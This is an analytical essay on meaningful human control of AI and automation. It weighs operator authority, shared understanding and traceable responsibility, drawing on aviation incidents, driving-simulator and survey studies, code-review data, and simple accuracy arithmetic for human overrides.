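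On Qantas 72, the captain reacted to the pitch-down at once, but working out its cause took far longer. The crew called the airline's maintenance centre in Sydney about 14 minutes after the first upset. Roughly 14 minutes later, the engineers pointed out that unit 1 was common to the fault messages, but they had no action to recommend. The crew was asking for advice, not permission, but the delay suggests that referring a decision to better-informed people is of little use when the operator has only seconds.

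At 120 km/h a car travels 400 metres in 12 seconds and nearly 1.2 kilometres in 35. Taking the wheel is usually simpler than diagnosing a failing aircraft, so drivers may need less time than these crews did. But both captains were trained professionals with a colleague beside them, while a driver may be alone and may not have touched the controls for an hour.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest that the system could draw the driver's attention back to the road or move to a fallback state. A car that can stop safely by itself does not need an immediate takeover, but stopping is not safe everywhere, and an aircraft cannot stop in flight. They also recommend shared control for situations that may change quickly beyond the domain the designers envisioned. A person who shares the steering with the machine is already involved when the situation changes. However, shared control makes the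 boundary less distinct, because leaving the domain no longer marks the point where control passes from one to the other.

### Limits set in advance and reasons that change

Moral reasons change over time, but a software limit stays the same until someone rewrites it. What Calvert calls "distal updating", such as Airbus's redesign after Qantas 72, protects later passengers, but during a flight only the crew can respond to a reason the designers did not anticipate.

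The checklist for US Airways 1549 had the same weakness. Airbus had written it for engine failures above 20,000 feet, where its aircraft spend most of their time, but the plane hit the geese at about 2,800 feet. The crew had three and a half minutes and completed about a third of the three-page checklist. A checklist cannot physically stop a pilot, so the captain was free to take a later step first.

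One remedy is to write exceptions into the limits. A NASA representative told the NTSB's inquiry that checklists could include "gates", which send the crew to a different step under certain conditions, such as being below 3,000 feet. The imaginary car could have a higher speed cap for medical emergencies. Gates let a system respond to changed circumstances without giving the operator a general power to override. But they cover only exceptions that somebody foresaw, and they require a reliable way to check that an exception applies.

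In a broader reply, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues leave the blurred boundaries of the moral domain to "deliberated analysis" of the people, the technology and their surroundings, because people disagree about moral questions and cannot reduce them to numbers. This analysis may even lead people to decide against using the AI in some contexts. On this reading, envelope protection applies to physical limits and human judgement to moral ones, so the two recommendations no longer conflict.

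This division works for a limit that nobody has a good reason to cross, such as the angle at which an airliner stalls. It works less well when a physical limit also settles a moral question. Software can enforce the speed cap, but the cap also determines how much risk to other road users is acceptable for the sake of an injured passenger. Treating the cap as a physical limit would leave that judgement with the designers, even if circumstances had changed.

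Deliberation also takes time. Designers can deliberate before a system operates, and investigators can do so afterwards, as the ATSB did for three years. But the captain of US Airways 1549 said that he and the first officer had no time to discuss every part of their decision. When a pilot pulls the stick, the software must carry out the command, weaken it or block it, even where the moral boundary is blurred. Designers therefore have to decide in advance whether the pilot or the software prevails when there is no time to deliberate.

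A hard limit is easiest to justify when crossing it would serve nobody's purposes, the sensors are reliable, and the operator cannot easily tell how close the danger is. A soft limit makes more sense when the operator is likely to know something the designers could not. Replacing a soft limit with a hard one always keeps the system more strictly within its domain and takes some authority from the operator. If the operator would have used that authority well, people may end up with less control over the system, contrary to the claim that improving any one property gives them more.

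## Shared understanding against alertness and felt responsibility

An operator who is allowed to override a system still has to notice when to do so. An accurate understanding of the system should help, but a car that closely follows its driver's intentions rarely gives the driver a reason to step in, and after an hour of smooth driving the driver may stop checking. Researchers call it complacency when people rely on automation so heavily that they no longer watch it closely and react late when it fails.

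A good fit could also weaken the forward link, the driver's awareness of being responsible. If the car pulls out to overtake just as the driver was about to, the driver may agree with the manoeuvre but feel no more responsible for it than a passenger would.

"Shared understanding" can mean that the driver has an accurate picture of the car, including its weaknesses, or merely that the car does what the driver wanted. Of these, only knowing the car's weaknesses gives the driver a reason to stay alert. The representation property requires the accurate picture, but most experiments measure something closer to whether the car does what the driver wanted.

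### Sharing or trading the steering

Engineers call it traded control when a person and a machine work on the same task at different times. For example, the car steers while the driver supervises and occasionally takes over. In shared control, both work at once. Shared control is called haptic when it works through forces on the steering wheel. The driver can feel which way the car is steering and either give way or push back.

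de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, wrote up a debate that they had held in front of students for ten years. They list six pitfalls of automation, including loss of awareness, loss of skill and misuse, and associate all of them with traded control. A supervising driver may lose track of the traffic, or of which functions the car is currently performing. One of the three argues that haptic shared control is the remedy, because a driver who never stops steering can catch the automation's errors when it suddenly reaches its limits. Another argues that traded control is the more promising way to make roads safer. They end by agreeing that shared control works better in surroundings of medium complexity and traded control in simple ones.

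de Winter and colleagues also mention several cases in which automation made drivers more aware of the traffic. This can happen when drivers have a reason to stay attentive, probably because the car has freed some of their attention. Complacency is therefore a risk of traded control, not a certain result of it.

### The simulator experiment

George and colleagues compared the two forms of control using questions derived from the properties. Three of the researchers had helped devise the properties, so the experiment is not an independent test of the framework. The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, came from the student and research community at Delft. Wearing a virtual reality headset, each steered a car along a rural road but could not control its speed, which was fixed at 50 km/h. To pass slower vehicles, they had to move into the oncoming lane. After one drive without automation, each participant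 made eight automated drives of about 100 seconds, four with each form of control, in random order.

Under haptic shared control, the driver and the automation could both turn the wheel at any moment. Under traded control, the automation steered alone until the driver applied more than a small torque (0.2 newton metres), which gave the driver full control. Once the driver's torque had stayed below that level for a second, the automation gradually took over again.

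Every automated drive included a silent failure, in which the car behaved as if it had not detected a motorcyclist and steered, without warning, onto a path that would hit them unless the driver intervened. The researchers changed the target motorcyclist's position between drives so that participants could not learn it. They had also told participants that the system was still in development and might cause collisions, and that they needed to intervene when it behaved unsafely.

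Some of the results suggest that a better fit between driver and automation comes with less control. The more the driver's steering force opposed the automation's, the less the driver felt that the car understood their intentions (β = -0.34, p = 0.001). Here β is the slope in a statistical model, and a negative value means the rating tended to fall as the conflict rose. Of 15 predicted links between behaviour and ratings, the data confirmed only this one. Under shared control, however, drives with more conflict received higher ratings for sufficient control (β = 0.39, p = 0.01). Taken at face value, these results imply that a car that agreed more with its driver would score better on a measure of the representation property and worse on a measure of the authority property.

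Slower reactions to the failure were also associated with a stronger feeling of control (β = 0.24, p = 0.01), the opposite of what George and colleagues had predicted. Complacency could explain this, since a driver who feels in control may relax and react late. George and colleagues doubt this explanation because drivers under shared control felt more in control and also reacted faster. But their model already adjusted for the type of control, so the association is between drives with the same type of control, and comparing the two types cannot rule out complacency. They also suggest that a late reaction requires a large correction, which feels more like control than a small early one. The drivers gave their ratings after each drive, so the data cannot show whether the feeling or the delay came first.

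The drivers' written comments fit the worry about responsibility better. One driver felt less responsible because the car could have completed the manoeuvre without help. The feeling of responsibility also weakened on monotonous stretches of road and, under traded control, when the car's intended action matched what the driver wanted. Distrust strengthened it, as with one driver who felt more responsible partly because they had never driven such a system. George and colleagues cite only one or two drivers for most of these observations.

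Other results from the same experiment suggest the opposite. Drivers rated shared control higher than traded control for sufficient control, understanding the car and working together with it, so the measures of the two properties improved together. Under shared control, drivers also reacted faster (by 1.33 standard deviations), intervened more often, used less force and kept a longer minimum time to collision with the motorcyclist. Ratings of responsibility were fairly high under both forms of control and did not differ significantly.

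This comparison is more informative about design than the slopes are. A designer can choose the form of control but not how hard drivers will push against it on a particular drive, and every participant tried both forms. Participants had to oppose the car in every drive to save the motorcyclist, so some of the measured conflict was successful correction, which could easily make a driver feel both misunderstood and in control. Because this could explain the slopes, they don't show that a car with better intentions would leave its driver with less control.

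Shared control's advantage in reaction time is probably smaller than it looks. Under traded control, a reaction began when the driver's force switched the automation off. Under shared control, it began when the driver's force conflicted with the automation's, which might happen simply because the driver was already holding the wheel firmly when the car swerved. Shared control's advantage in minimum time to collision, which does not depend on this definition, was 0.35 standard deviations (p = 0.03). The traded control system was also basic, without the alarms or takeover requests that a commercial car might have.

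Both the slope of 0.39 and the comparison of ratings were exploratory, and George and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests. Seven ratings and nine measures of behaviour gave 63 possible slopes for each form of control, and about three of these would have p-values below 0.05 by chance. Each rating came from a single statement, although the properties have several parts. The statement about responsibility, for example, covered the forward link but not the backward link. The domain was the same under both forms of control, so the experiment did not test the effects of changing it.

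The car followed a recorded path and never adapted to the driver, so drivers who felt understood were responding to how the steering felt. George and colleagues conclude that careful tuning may be enough to produce this feeling. A manufacturer could then raise the rating by softening the steering, which would make it easier to override but wouldn't improve the car's model of the driver or the driver's model of the car.

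### Complacency on real roads

The drivers met eight failures in about 14 minutes, whereas a car owner may drive for months without meeting one, so the drivers had little opportunity to become complacent. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* warns that participants who repeatedly meet the same few failures can become highly practised at responding to them.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, studied three groups of drivers who each had a car with a partial automation system for a month. The system required them to keep their hands on the wheel. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, drivers in all three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often with the system on than off. In two of the groups, drivers using the system were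 more likely to be distracted in the second half of the month than in the first, as one would expect if trust grew with experience. The difference between driving with the system on and off is harder to interpret, because drivers chose when to use it and may have chosen the easiest roads.

Shared steering may counteract some of this. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, surveyed 1,260 American owners of cars with partial automation. Ford's and Nissan's systems kept helping while the driver steered within the lane, a design the researchers call cooperative. Tesla's and General Motors' systems stopped centring the car as soon as the driver steered. Owners watched videos of a car like theirs and said what they would do in three situations: driving on an empty stretch of road, passing a truck and trailer that drove close to the lane line, and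 passing the same truck after it had swerved in and out of its lane.

In the two scenes with the truck, owners of cooperative systems were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. In all three scenes they were more willing to steer towards the side of the lane. Ford and General Motors, one from each pair of makes, both allow hands-free driving on some roads, so permission to drive hands-free is unlikely to explain the difference. But people who buy different makes of car may differ in other ways, and their answers about a video may not match how they drive after an hour on the motorway.

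The survey also separates understanding from engagement. Owners had to show that they could read a display like the one in their own car before they could take part. Even so, most owners of every make believed that their system was cooperative, including those whose system switched off when they steered. Drivers of the two kinds of car therefore had similar beliefs about how their systems worked, but differed in how willing they were to keep their hands on the wheel. Perhaps the habit of steering with the car kept drivers of cooperative systems involved, whether or not they could describe what the car was doing. If so, a design can make drivers more alert without improving their understanding of the car, and better understanding may not be enough to keep them alert.

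### Feeling in control and feeling responsible

In psychology, the sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* gives the example of flipping a light switch and feeling that you made the room brighter. The sense of agency matters for the forward link because people who do not feel that they caused something are less likely to accept moral responsibility for it.

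More automation often reduces this feeling. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) reports a study of robots that combine a user's commands with the robot's own. Giving the robot more autonomy improved task performance but weakened the user's sense of agency, which the traceability property depends on. In earlier studies, some users preferred to operate a robot directly even though they performed worse that way.

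A system that achieves what its user wants may still preserve the user's sense of agency. In *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*, Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues (2025) had participants aim at target areas on a screen and manipulated what they saw of the result. Participants' sense of agency depended only on whether the result matched their goal, even when their movement had not been suitable for achieving it. The usual theory is instead that people feel agency when the result matches what they predicted from their own movement.

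This weakens the argument that a well-fitting car must make its driver feel like a passenger. It also raises the concern that drivers could feel in control of a good outcome to which they had contributed little, and that feeling would not help them recover when the car later failed. Schreiner and colleagues studied people aiming at a screen, so it is uncertain whether the finding carries over to a car that steers for minutes at a time.

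The timing of assistance also matters. *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* describes an experiment on car braking in which assistance came slightly after the event that required it. Drivers performed better with this help than without it and reported a similar sense of agency. In other experiments, people felt more agency when a machine helped them control something unpredictable, even when they knew it was helping. This increase may disappear when people already feel firmly in control, as most drivers presumably do on an ordinary road.

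The sense of agency is also a poor guide when people instruct a machine and let it act. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) adapts an experiment on pairs of people, replacing one person in each pair with a computer. Participants who instructed the computer lacked the immediate feeling of agency that comes before reflection. The paper concludes that designers who want people to take responsibility for such instructions cannot rely on instinct.

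But people can know they are responsible without feeling it in this immediate way. One driver in the Delft simulator said they knew they were responsible even when they were not controlling the car. George and colleagues suggest that telling drivers beforehand about their responsibility was enough for them to accept it, which may be why the ratings did not differ between the two forms of control. A designer could therefore use instructions and reminders to support the forward link even where automation weakens the sense of agency.

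However, reminders do not make drivers more able to act. If a manufacturer convinces drivers that they are responsible while the car makes them inattentive, it has improved their awareness under the traceability property, but they still lack the ability that the authority property requires.

### Explanations and over-reliance

The obvious way to create shared understanding with an AI system that gives advice is to have it explain its advice. An explanation that improved understanding would help people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice, but one that only made the system more convincing would lead them to accept more of both. Accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance, and it is the equivalent of complacency for people who use advisory systems.

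Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested this with 240 people in Germany and Austria with experience of buying or assessing used cars. Each participant judged whether the prices in 16 advertisements were reasonable or too high. They also saw an AI's verdict, which was correct for 75% of the cars. The researchers randomly assigned them to see the verdict alone; the verdict with a written explanation; the verdict with two more, one based only on the photographs and one only on the specifications; or all three verdicts with explanations.

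| Addition to the AI's verdict | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Written explanations | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| Separate verdicts for photographs and specifications | 69.8% → 74.7% | 41.9% → 35.8% |

Explanations made people more likely to follow correct advice but did not help them spot wrong advice. People with explanations rejected slightly less of the wrong advice, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The separate verdicts gave people more information about how the AI had reached its conclusion, but people who saw them rejected less of its wrong advice (p = 0.04). They changed their behaviour only when the two verdicts agreed, which they took as a sign that the AI was right. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not its verdicts agreed. Outside the experiment, agreement between two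 sources is often some evidence that they are right, so relying on it was reasonable, but it could not help people here.

Relying more on the AI helped participants overall in this task. They judged between 62% and 67% of the cars correctly, depending on what they saw, and would have reached 75% by always following the AI. Explanations improved their final decisions because participants deferred more often, but deferring more is dangerous when a rare error does far more harm than overpaying for a car. Explanations do not always increase deference. In an experiment on dividing decisions between people and AI, explaining consequences increased disagreement.

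An explanation can also replace a person's own checking. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI fact-checker. For each of eight claims, participants saw the AI's verdict and its level of certainty, then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. They could also open the two documents the AI had relied on. Some were given an explanation of the verdict, and others an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain.

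Participants found the documents the most useful source of information in every condition, but used them less often when they had an explanation. They went back to the documents when an explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. People who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, while people who trusted it less tended to use the documents. The experiment did not manipulate trust, so it cannot show whether distrust made people check. The pattern resembles the comment of the driver who felt more responsible in an unfamiliar car.

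Before settling on this design, Warren and colleagues ran early trials in which they asked people whether each claim was true and set no time limit. People often became absorbed in the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and allowed five minutes for each claim. Easy access to evidence and plenty of time had kept people judging the claims themselves, but had also made the AI much less useful.

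People do not automatically hand over a decision to a system that shares their reasons. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people three AI advisers on everyday moral dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday or prepare for work. The first adviser recommended the option that fitted the person's values but did not argue from those values. The second argued from them but recommended the opposite option, and the third argued from them and recommended the option that fitted. When choosing whom to ask, participants most often preferred the second adviser (40% of choices). Many apparently wanted to hear a different conclusion argued from their own values.

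Park and colleagues then asked which adviser, if any, participants would use for new tasks. Participants rejected all three in 12% of choices when the adviser would only advise them, and in 38% when it would act on their behalf. This counts against the idea that people readily hand over decisions once an AI fits their values. But the choices were hypothetical, and complacency usually sets in after people have handed over a task and seen it go well.

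Mishra and colleagues propose that a system should show its separate verdicts only when they conflict, show what the conflict means for its reliability, and explain the conflict instead of arguing for each verdict. They have not tested this design, but it would direct people's attention to cases where they might need to disagree. A comparable design in the simulator would display the road users the car had detected, so the driver could see that the motorcyclist was missing from the display. But the driver would have to look at the display while overtaking into oncoming traffic.

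## Traceable decisions against time to judge them

Recording who made each decision takes time, often from the people who need that time to make the decisions. The traceability property calls for a log of human decisions. An organisation could also require a named person to approve each of the AI's recommendations, so that it could trace every outcome to an individual.

But if recommendations arrive faster than anyone can consider them, the people named will barely have looked at them. This rubber-stamping weakens the forward link, because someone who approves out of habit is hardly thinking about being responsible for each approval. A manager who merely signs off on hiring recommendations may have lost the ability to judge them, yet the signature would still count as a backward link.

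### The cost of signing everything

Suppose a reviewer at a benefits office has 60 minutes to check 40 decisions that an AI has proposed, 5 of which are wrong. Software flags 10 as doubtful, including 4 of the 5 errors. The reviewer can examine the flagged cases properly or sign off on all 40 quickly. The catch rates here are assumptions.

| | Flagged cases only | All cases |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per case | 6 | 1.5 |
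| Errors among the cases reviewed | 4 | 5 |
| Share of those errors caught | 80% | 30% |
| Errors caught | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Cases with a reviewer's name | 25% | 100% |

When the reviewer signs every decision, four times as many decisions carry a signature, but the reviewer catches fewer than half as many errors. On average, 3.5 wrong decisions go out instead of 1.8, all under the reviewer's name. An auditor who checked only whether each decision had a responsible person would prefer this arrangement.

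Universal sign-off catches more errors only if the reviewer finds over 64% of them (3.2 out of 5) in a quarter of the time per case. That could happen if the errors were obvious, such as a missing document. People may also check more carefully when they know others can identify them later, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect, but here the extra care would have to more than double the catch rate.

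The comparison also depends on how well the software chooses which cases to flag. If it flagged cases at random, the 10 would contain 1.25 errors on average and the reviewer would catch only one, which is worse than signing everything. With these catch rates, selective review catches more errors than signing everything when the flagged cases contain at least two of the five errors. Somebody therefore has to know that the flags are good, but no reviewer sees the errors that the software misses.

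An error missed in the 30 unsigned cases can still be traced to a person if the office records who decided to release unflagged cases without review, and why. This link is less direct, since that person never saw the claimant's file. But they may have had weeks to consider the rule, while the reviewer had 90 seconds for each case.

### A signature without a real choice

A reviewer with little time may in practice only be able to accept what the AI proposes. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how people in roughly this position feel about their responsibility. They had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with up to seven seconds to respond to each. The screen showed six possible actions, of which an AI had disabled none, two, four or five as unsafe, depending on the group. In the first nine emergencies, the AI always left the right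 action available. In the last, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they were.

People with a single available action decided faster and more accurately than the others, as expected, since the AI had left them the right answer. They also felt less responsible for the crash, less knowledgeable, and less like its cause. Whether people had two, four or six actions made no significant difference to how responsible they felt. Participants could also reject all the available actions, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues call rejection a pseudo-choice because it could not save the drone.

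A log would name an overseer in all four groups, so the backward link would look equally strong in each. The forward link was weaker in the group with one action. Nobody in any group could have prevented the last crash, but people in the other three presumably felt more responsible because they thought another choice might have worked. This weakens the reply that people with one action were right to feel less responsible, and that the fault would lie with a log that presented them as decision-makers.

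A designer could exploit this by adding a useless second option, which would make overseers feel responsible without giving them more control. Faas and colleagues warn against such designs and argue that they should not satisfy legal requirements for human oversight. The participants were not experts, nothing real was at stake, and the experiment varied the number of options rather than the time for each decision. The experiment therefore supports the general worry about signatures more than any estimate of how quickly responsibility declines as a reviewer's workload grows.

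### Code review at one company

Software companies are one place to see what happens to approvals when AI multiplies the work. A developer who wants to change the code submits a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before the change is merged. The system records who submitted each request and who approved it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the figure for early 2025. The company's total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer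 had about twice as much to review.

The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at around half. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment, which suggests that each reviewer's capacity for detailed review was more or less fixed.

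A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing to say. He and colleagues did not measure how long people spent reading. They compared changes that the company had labelled as AI-written with other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. The AI-written changes were no less likely to get a human review. After the target was set, they received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. Reviewers do not seem to have been less careful with AI-written code than with other code.

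The company also did not require a person to approve every change. It let the share of changes reviewed by people fall, and later allowed some to pass with only automatic approval. The study is therefore evidence about what overloaded reviewers do, and only indirectly about mandatory sign-off, which would have given these reviewers even more work.

#### What the flat revert rates show

Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, usually because something went wrong, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. They should have become more common if reviewers had begun approving many changes that quickly broke the product. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. Authors were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the week or two after an AI-written change. These results are reasonable evidence against a sudden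 collapse in quality.

The share of reverts is weak evidence of whether the reviewers were still exercising judgement, partly because it could fall while the number of reverts grew. Estimated reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, but pull requests as a whole rose to 1.8 times theirs. A revert also requires somebody to notice the fault, which may take longer when fewer people read the code. He and colleagues add that these measures miss defects, service incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. The merge rate is even weaker evidence, because it measures how often changes pass review and the review itself had changed.

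The figures also fit a less worrying explanation, that much of the earlier human review had prevented few serious faults. If so, the company would have lost little quality by reducing that review. It could still have lost control in the sense used for tracing, which requires someone to understand the system. Even when the code works well, a person who approves it without reading it is named in the record but may not understand it.

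Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises one study in which many AI-generated pull requests received no review and people often steered the AI instead of checking its code independently. Someone who steers an AI and then approves the result is partly reviewing their own work. Another study it summarises, of 278,790 review conversations, found 11.8% more rounds of human review for AI-generated code than for human-written code, but He and colleagues found no difference. In open-source projects, according to *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. Among these, changes from developers with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

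These findings are hard to apply to hiring, benefits or medicine. Programmers can test code, watch it run and undo it. A manager who wrongly rejects an applicant will probably never see how that person would have done the job, and an applicant who never sees a score has little basis for a complaint. A low rate of corrections would be even weaker evidence of good judgement in these fields than it is in software.

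### Actions without a separate human decision

A log can list human decisions only if they are separate from one another. Two of the methods Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend for other properties make decisions hard to separate.

Shared control is one case in which even a perfect record of the forces may not settle who caused a collision. Suppose a driver and a car both steer to the right, each with a torque of 2 newton metres, and either torque alone would have been enough to hit a cyclist. Under the usual test, a party caused the harm if it would not have happened without that party's action. Here, removing either party's action alone would not have prevented the collision. The forces are also not independent, since a driver may turn the wheel partly because the car is already pulling it. One driver in the Delft simulator felt less responsible under shared control after feeling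 forced into certain moves, but in the log that driver would appear to agree with the car.

Traded control leaves a clearer record of who was steering. But the simulator drivers rated shared control higher on the measures of authority and representation, so a manufacturer that switched to traded control might improve traceability but weaken those two properties. The record can also mislead. If the driver grabs the wheel one second before a crash, the log will show that the driver was in control when it happened.

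Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues point to work that uses information theory to quantify how far a person caused an outcome, but they say its simplifying assumptions need to be addressed before it can handle realistic settings. George and colleagues also see a need for objective measures of responsibility in traffic, partly because outside observers may wrongly blame the drivers of partially automated cars.

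The other method is to let the AI infer what people want from their behaviour. For example, a car might detect that its driver is checking the mirror and drifting towards the centre line, infer that the driver wants to overtake, and pull out. Even if the inference is right, the driver may not have decided to overtake, in which case there is no decision for the log to link to the manoeuvre.

The car could ask for confirmation each time, which would bring back the problem of too many approvals. It could announce its plan and go ahead unless the driver objected, but then silence would count as consent even if the driver hadn't noticed the announcement. Or the log could point to the engineers who decided which signals count as an intention and how certain the software must be before acting on one. The engineers made a real human decision and had time to think about it. Their decision explains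 why the car pulls out in situations of this kind, but it doesn't show whether this driver wanted to overtake.

Inferences from many people's judgments are even harder to trace. Suppose the hiring system learned to favour confident speakers from staff reviews in which dozens of managers had each rated such people a little higher. No manager decided that confidence should count in hiring, and perhaps none would have agreed to it.

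### The problem of many hands and the moral crumple zone

When several people contribute to a result, it becomes less clear who is responsible for it, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add a "problem of many things", because sensors, software and several AI systems may also influence one another. They worry that spreading responsibility across many users can leave nobody feeling morally engaged. A log with twenty names might then satisfy the backward link even if each person assumed that the others were paying attention.

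In practice, blame often falls on one person anyway. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator becomes a "moral crumple zone" that protects the technological system by taking the blame for a failure over which they had limited control. This can be accidental or intentional. Elish wrote after a self-driving Uber had killed a pedestrian in 2018 and its safety driver faced possible criminal charges.

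One of Elish's main examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. Backup pipes could not replace it because a valve had been left closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators had no direct gauge of the cooling water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the remaining emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

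Newspapers blamed the meltdown on human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems, but also wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But designers had built a control room that misled them, managers had tolerated the clogging for weeks and had the valves tested in a way that cut corners, and regulators had paid too little attention to maintenance. People who traced the meltdown to the operators had found a real cause, but they went wrong by neglecting the others.

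*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) finds the same pattern in AI, where putting a "human in the loop" can shift liability to users and contractors while the system's providers disclaim responsibility for later harms. Requiring a named approver could encourage this by guaranteeing that someone close to the outcome can be blamed.

Defenders of traceability can reply that this misuses the property. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that links should run to engineers, designers and managers as well as operators and users, and that those who exert more control should carry more responsibility. In the benefits office, the record for a wrong decision would include whoever gave one reviewer an hour for 40 cases and whoever required a signature on each. An investigator would then see that the reviewer had 90 seconds per case, and would find it harder to blame the reviewer alone.

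This answers the objection in principle, but organisations are likely to build the links unevenly. Software can automatically record an operator's click with a name and a time. A staffing decision may emerge from several meetings and a budget, and managers have little reason to document choices that could later count against them. An organisation that starts by logging clicks would make more of its decisions traceable, but it might also make its operators easier to scapegoat.

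Documenting links to designers and managers takes almost none of the operator's time, because those people made their decisions earlier. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which code may go through without human review, set targets for the depth of review as well as its coverage, and monitor the code that people no longer read. The first recommendation means that somebody can answer for the decision to leave code unreviewed.

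Monitoring takes some of the reviewer's time. The benefits office could replace one of the ten flagged cases with a random case from the 30 unflagged ones. The reviewer would then catch about 0.3 fewer errors an hour, and would find an error that the flags had missed only about once every 37 hours. This is a slow way to learn whether the flagging rule works, but without some check of this kind, the person accountable for the rule could not know.

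## Matching authority to ability when the system performs better

The reviewer in the benefits office lacked the time to judge each case. If the office hired enough staff to fix that, and the software still decided claims correctly more often than the reviewers did, it would be harder to justify letting a reviewer overrule it.

The authority property includes a rule that might seem to settle the matter. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take it from research on human-machine systems by Flemisch and colleagues (2012):

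ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

A sleeping driver, for example, should not be in charge of the steering, and a passenger should not take the blame for it.

The rule limits the authority of each person or machine according to its own ability, not how it compares with the others. A reviewer who gets 85 claims in 100 right may be able enough to hold final authority, even if the software gets 95 right. The rule would also allow the office to give the decision to the software.

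### The reversed inequality

A few paragraphs after setting out the rule, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues write that "authority should not be smaller than ability". This is probably a slip, because it reverses the first inequality in their rule, but the wording is the same in the preprint and the journal version. They then advise finding out what people and AI can do and comparing this with the authority the design gives them, which fits either version of the inequality.

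If both inequalities held, authority would have to equal ability. Designers would have to give a system more authority whenever its software improved, so they could not hold back a capable system as a precaution. This would conflict with the domain property, under which people may decide that an AI ought not to do something it can do. Also, if the driver and the car can both brake, both would need authority over the brakes, and nothing would determine which prevails when they conflict.

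For people, requiring authority to be at least as great as ability has some appeal. A person who could prevent harm is in a bad position if the design stops them from acting, as happened to the captain of Qantas 72. Giving able people a minimum level of authority would rule this out, but a machine has no comparable claim to use its abilities.

### Meeting the rule by lowering everything

An operator with no ability, no authority and no responsibility satisfies the original rule that ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility, since 0 ≥ 0 ≥ 0. Suppose a driver scores 7 for ability, 6 for authority and 5 for responsibility on a ten-point scale, and years of automated driving reduce their ability to 3. The manufacturer could restore the order by retraining the driver. It could also remove the steering wheel and make the driver a passenger, which would satisfy the rule too and may well be cheaper.

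Lowering a user's responsibility to match their limited control is sometimes acceptable. Few people would want lift passengers to control the motor, for example. But someone else must then be responsible for the lift, such as the engineers who designed it or the officials who approved it, and they need enough ability and authority to carry that responsibility. If the manufacturer, the regulator and the owner each reduced their share of responsibility in the same way, they would all satisfy the rule, but nobody would answer for a crash.

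The rule therefore protects individuals from unfair blame but does not guarantee that anyone has control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add a separate requirement that some person be responsible for whatever an AI can do and is allowed to do. An assessor who looked only at the operator would see an improvement when the operator lost authority they were unable to use, even if nobody else had taken over the responsibility.

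### What an override costs

Giving a person the last word lowers accuracy if that person too often overrules a system that was right. Suppose software decides 100 cases and gets 95 right. An operator then reviews them all, corrects a share r of the 5 errors, and spoils a share s of the 95 correct answers. The number of correct decisions becomes:

95 + 5r − 95s

An operator who corrects a share r of the system's errors and spoils a share s of its correct answers improves the result only if 5r is greater than 95s, or s is below r/19. In 100 decisions, an operator who corrects 60% of the errors and spoils 5% of the correct answers gains 3 correct answers and loses 4.75, which lowers accuracy from 95% to 93.25%. This operator is 12 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one, but the system gives 19 times as many right answers as wrong ones. Even an operator who caught every error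 would lower accuracy by spoiling more than 5.3% of the correct answers.

The same operator would be very useful with a weaker system:

| Correct decisions by the system alone | With this operator | Largest share of correct answers the operator could spoil without doing harm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 88% | 15% |
| 90% | 91.5% | 6.7% |
| 95% | 93.25% | 3.2% |
| 99% | 94.65% | 0.6% |

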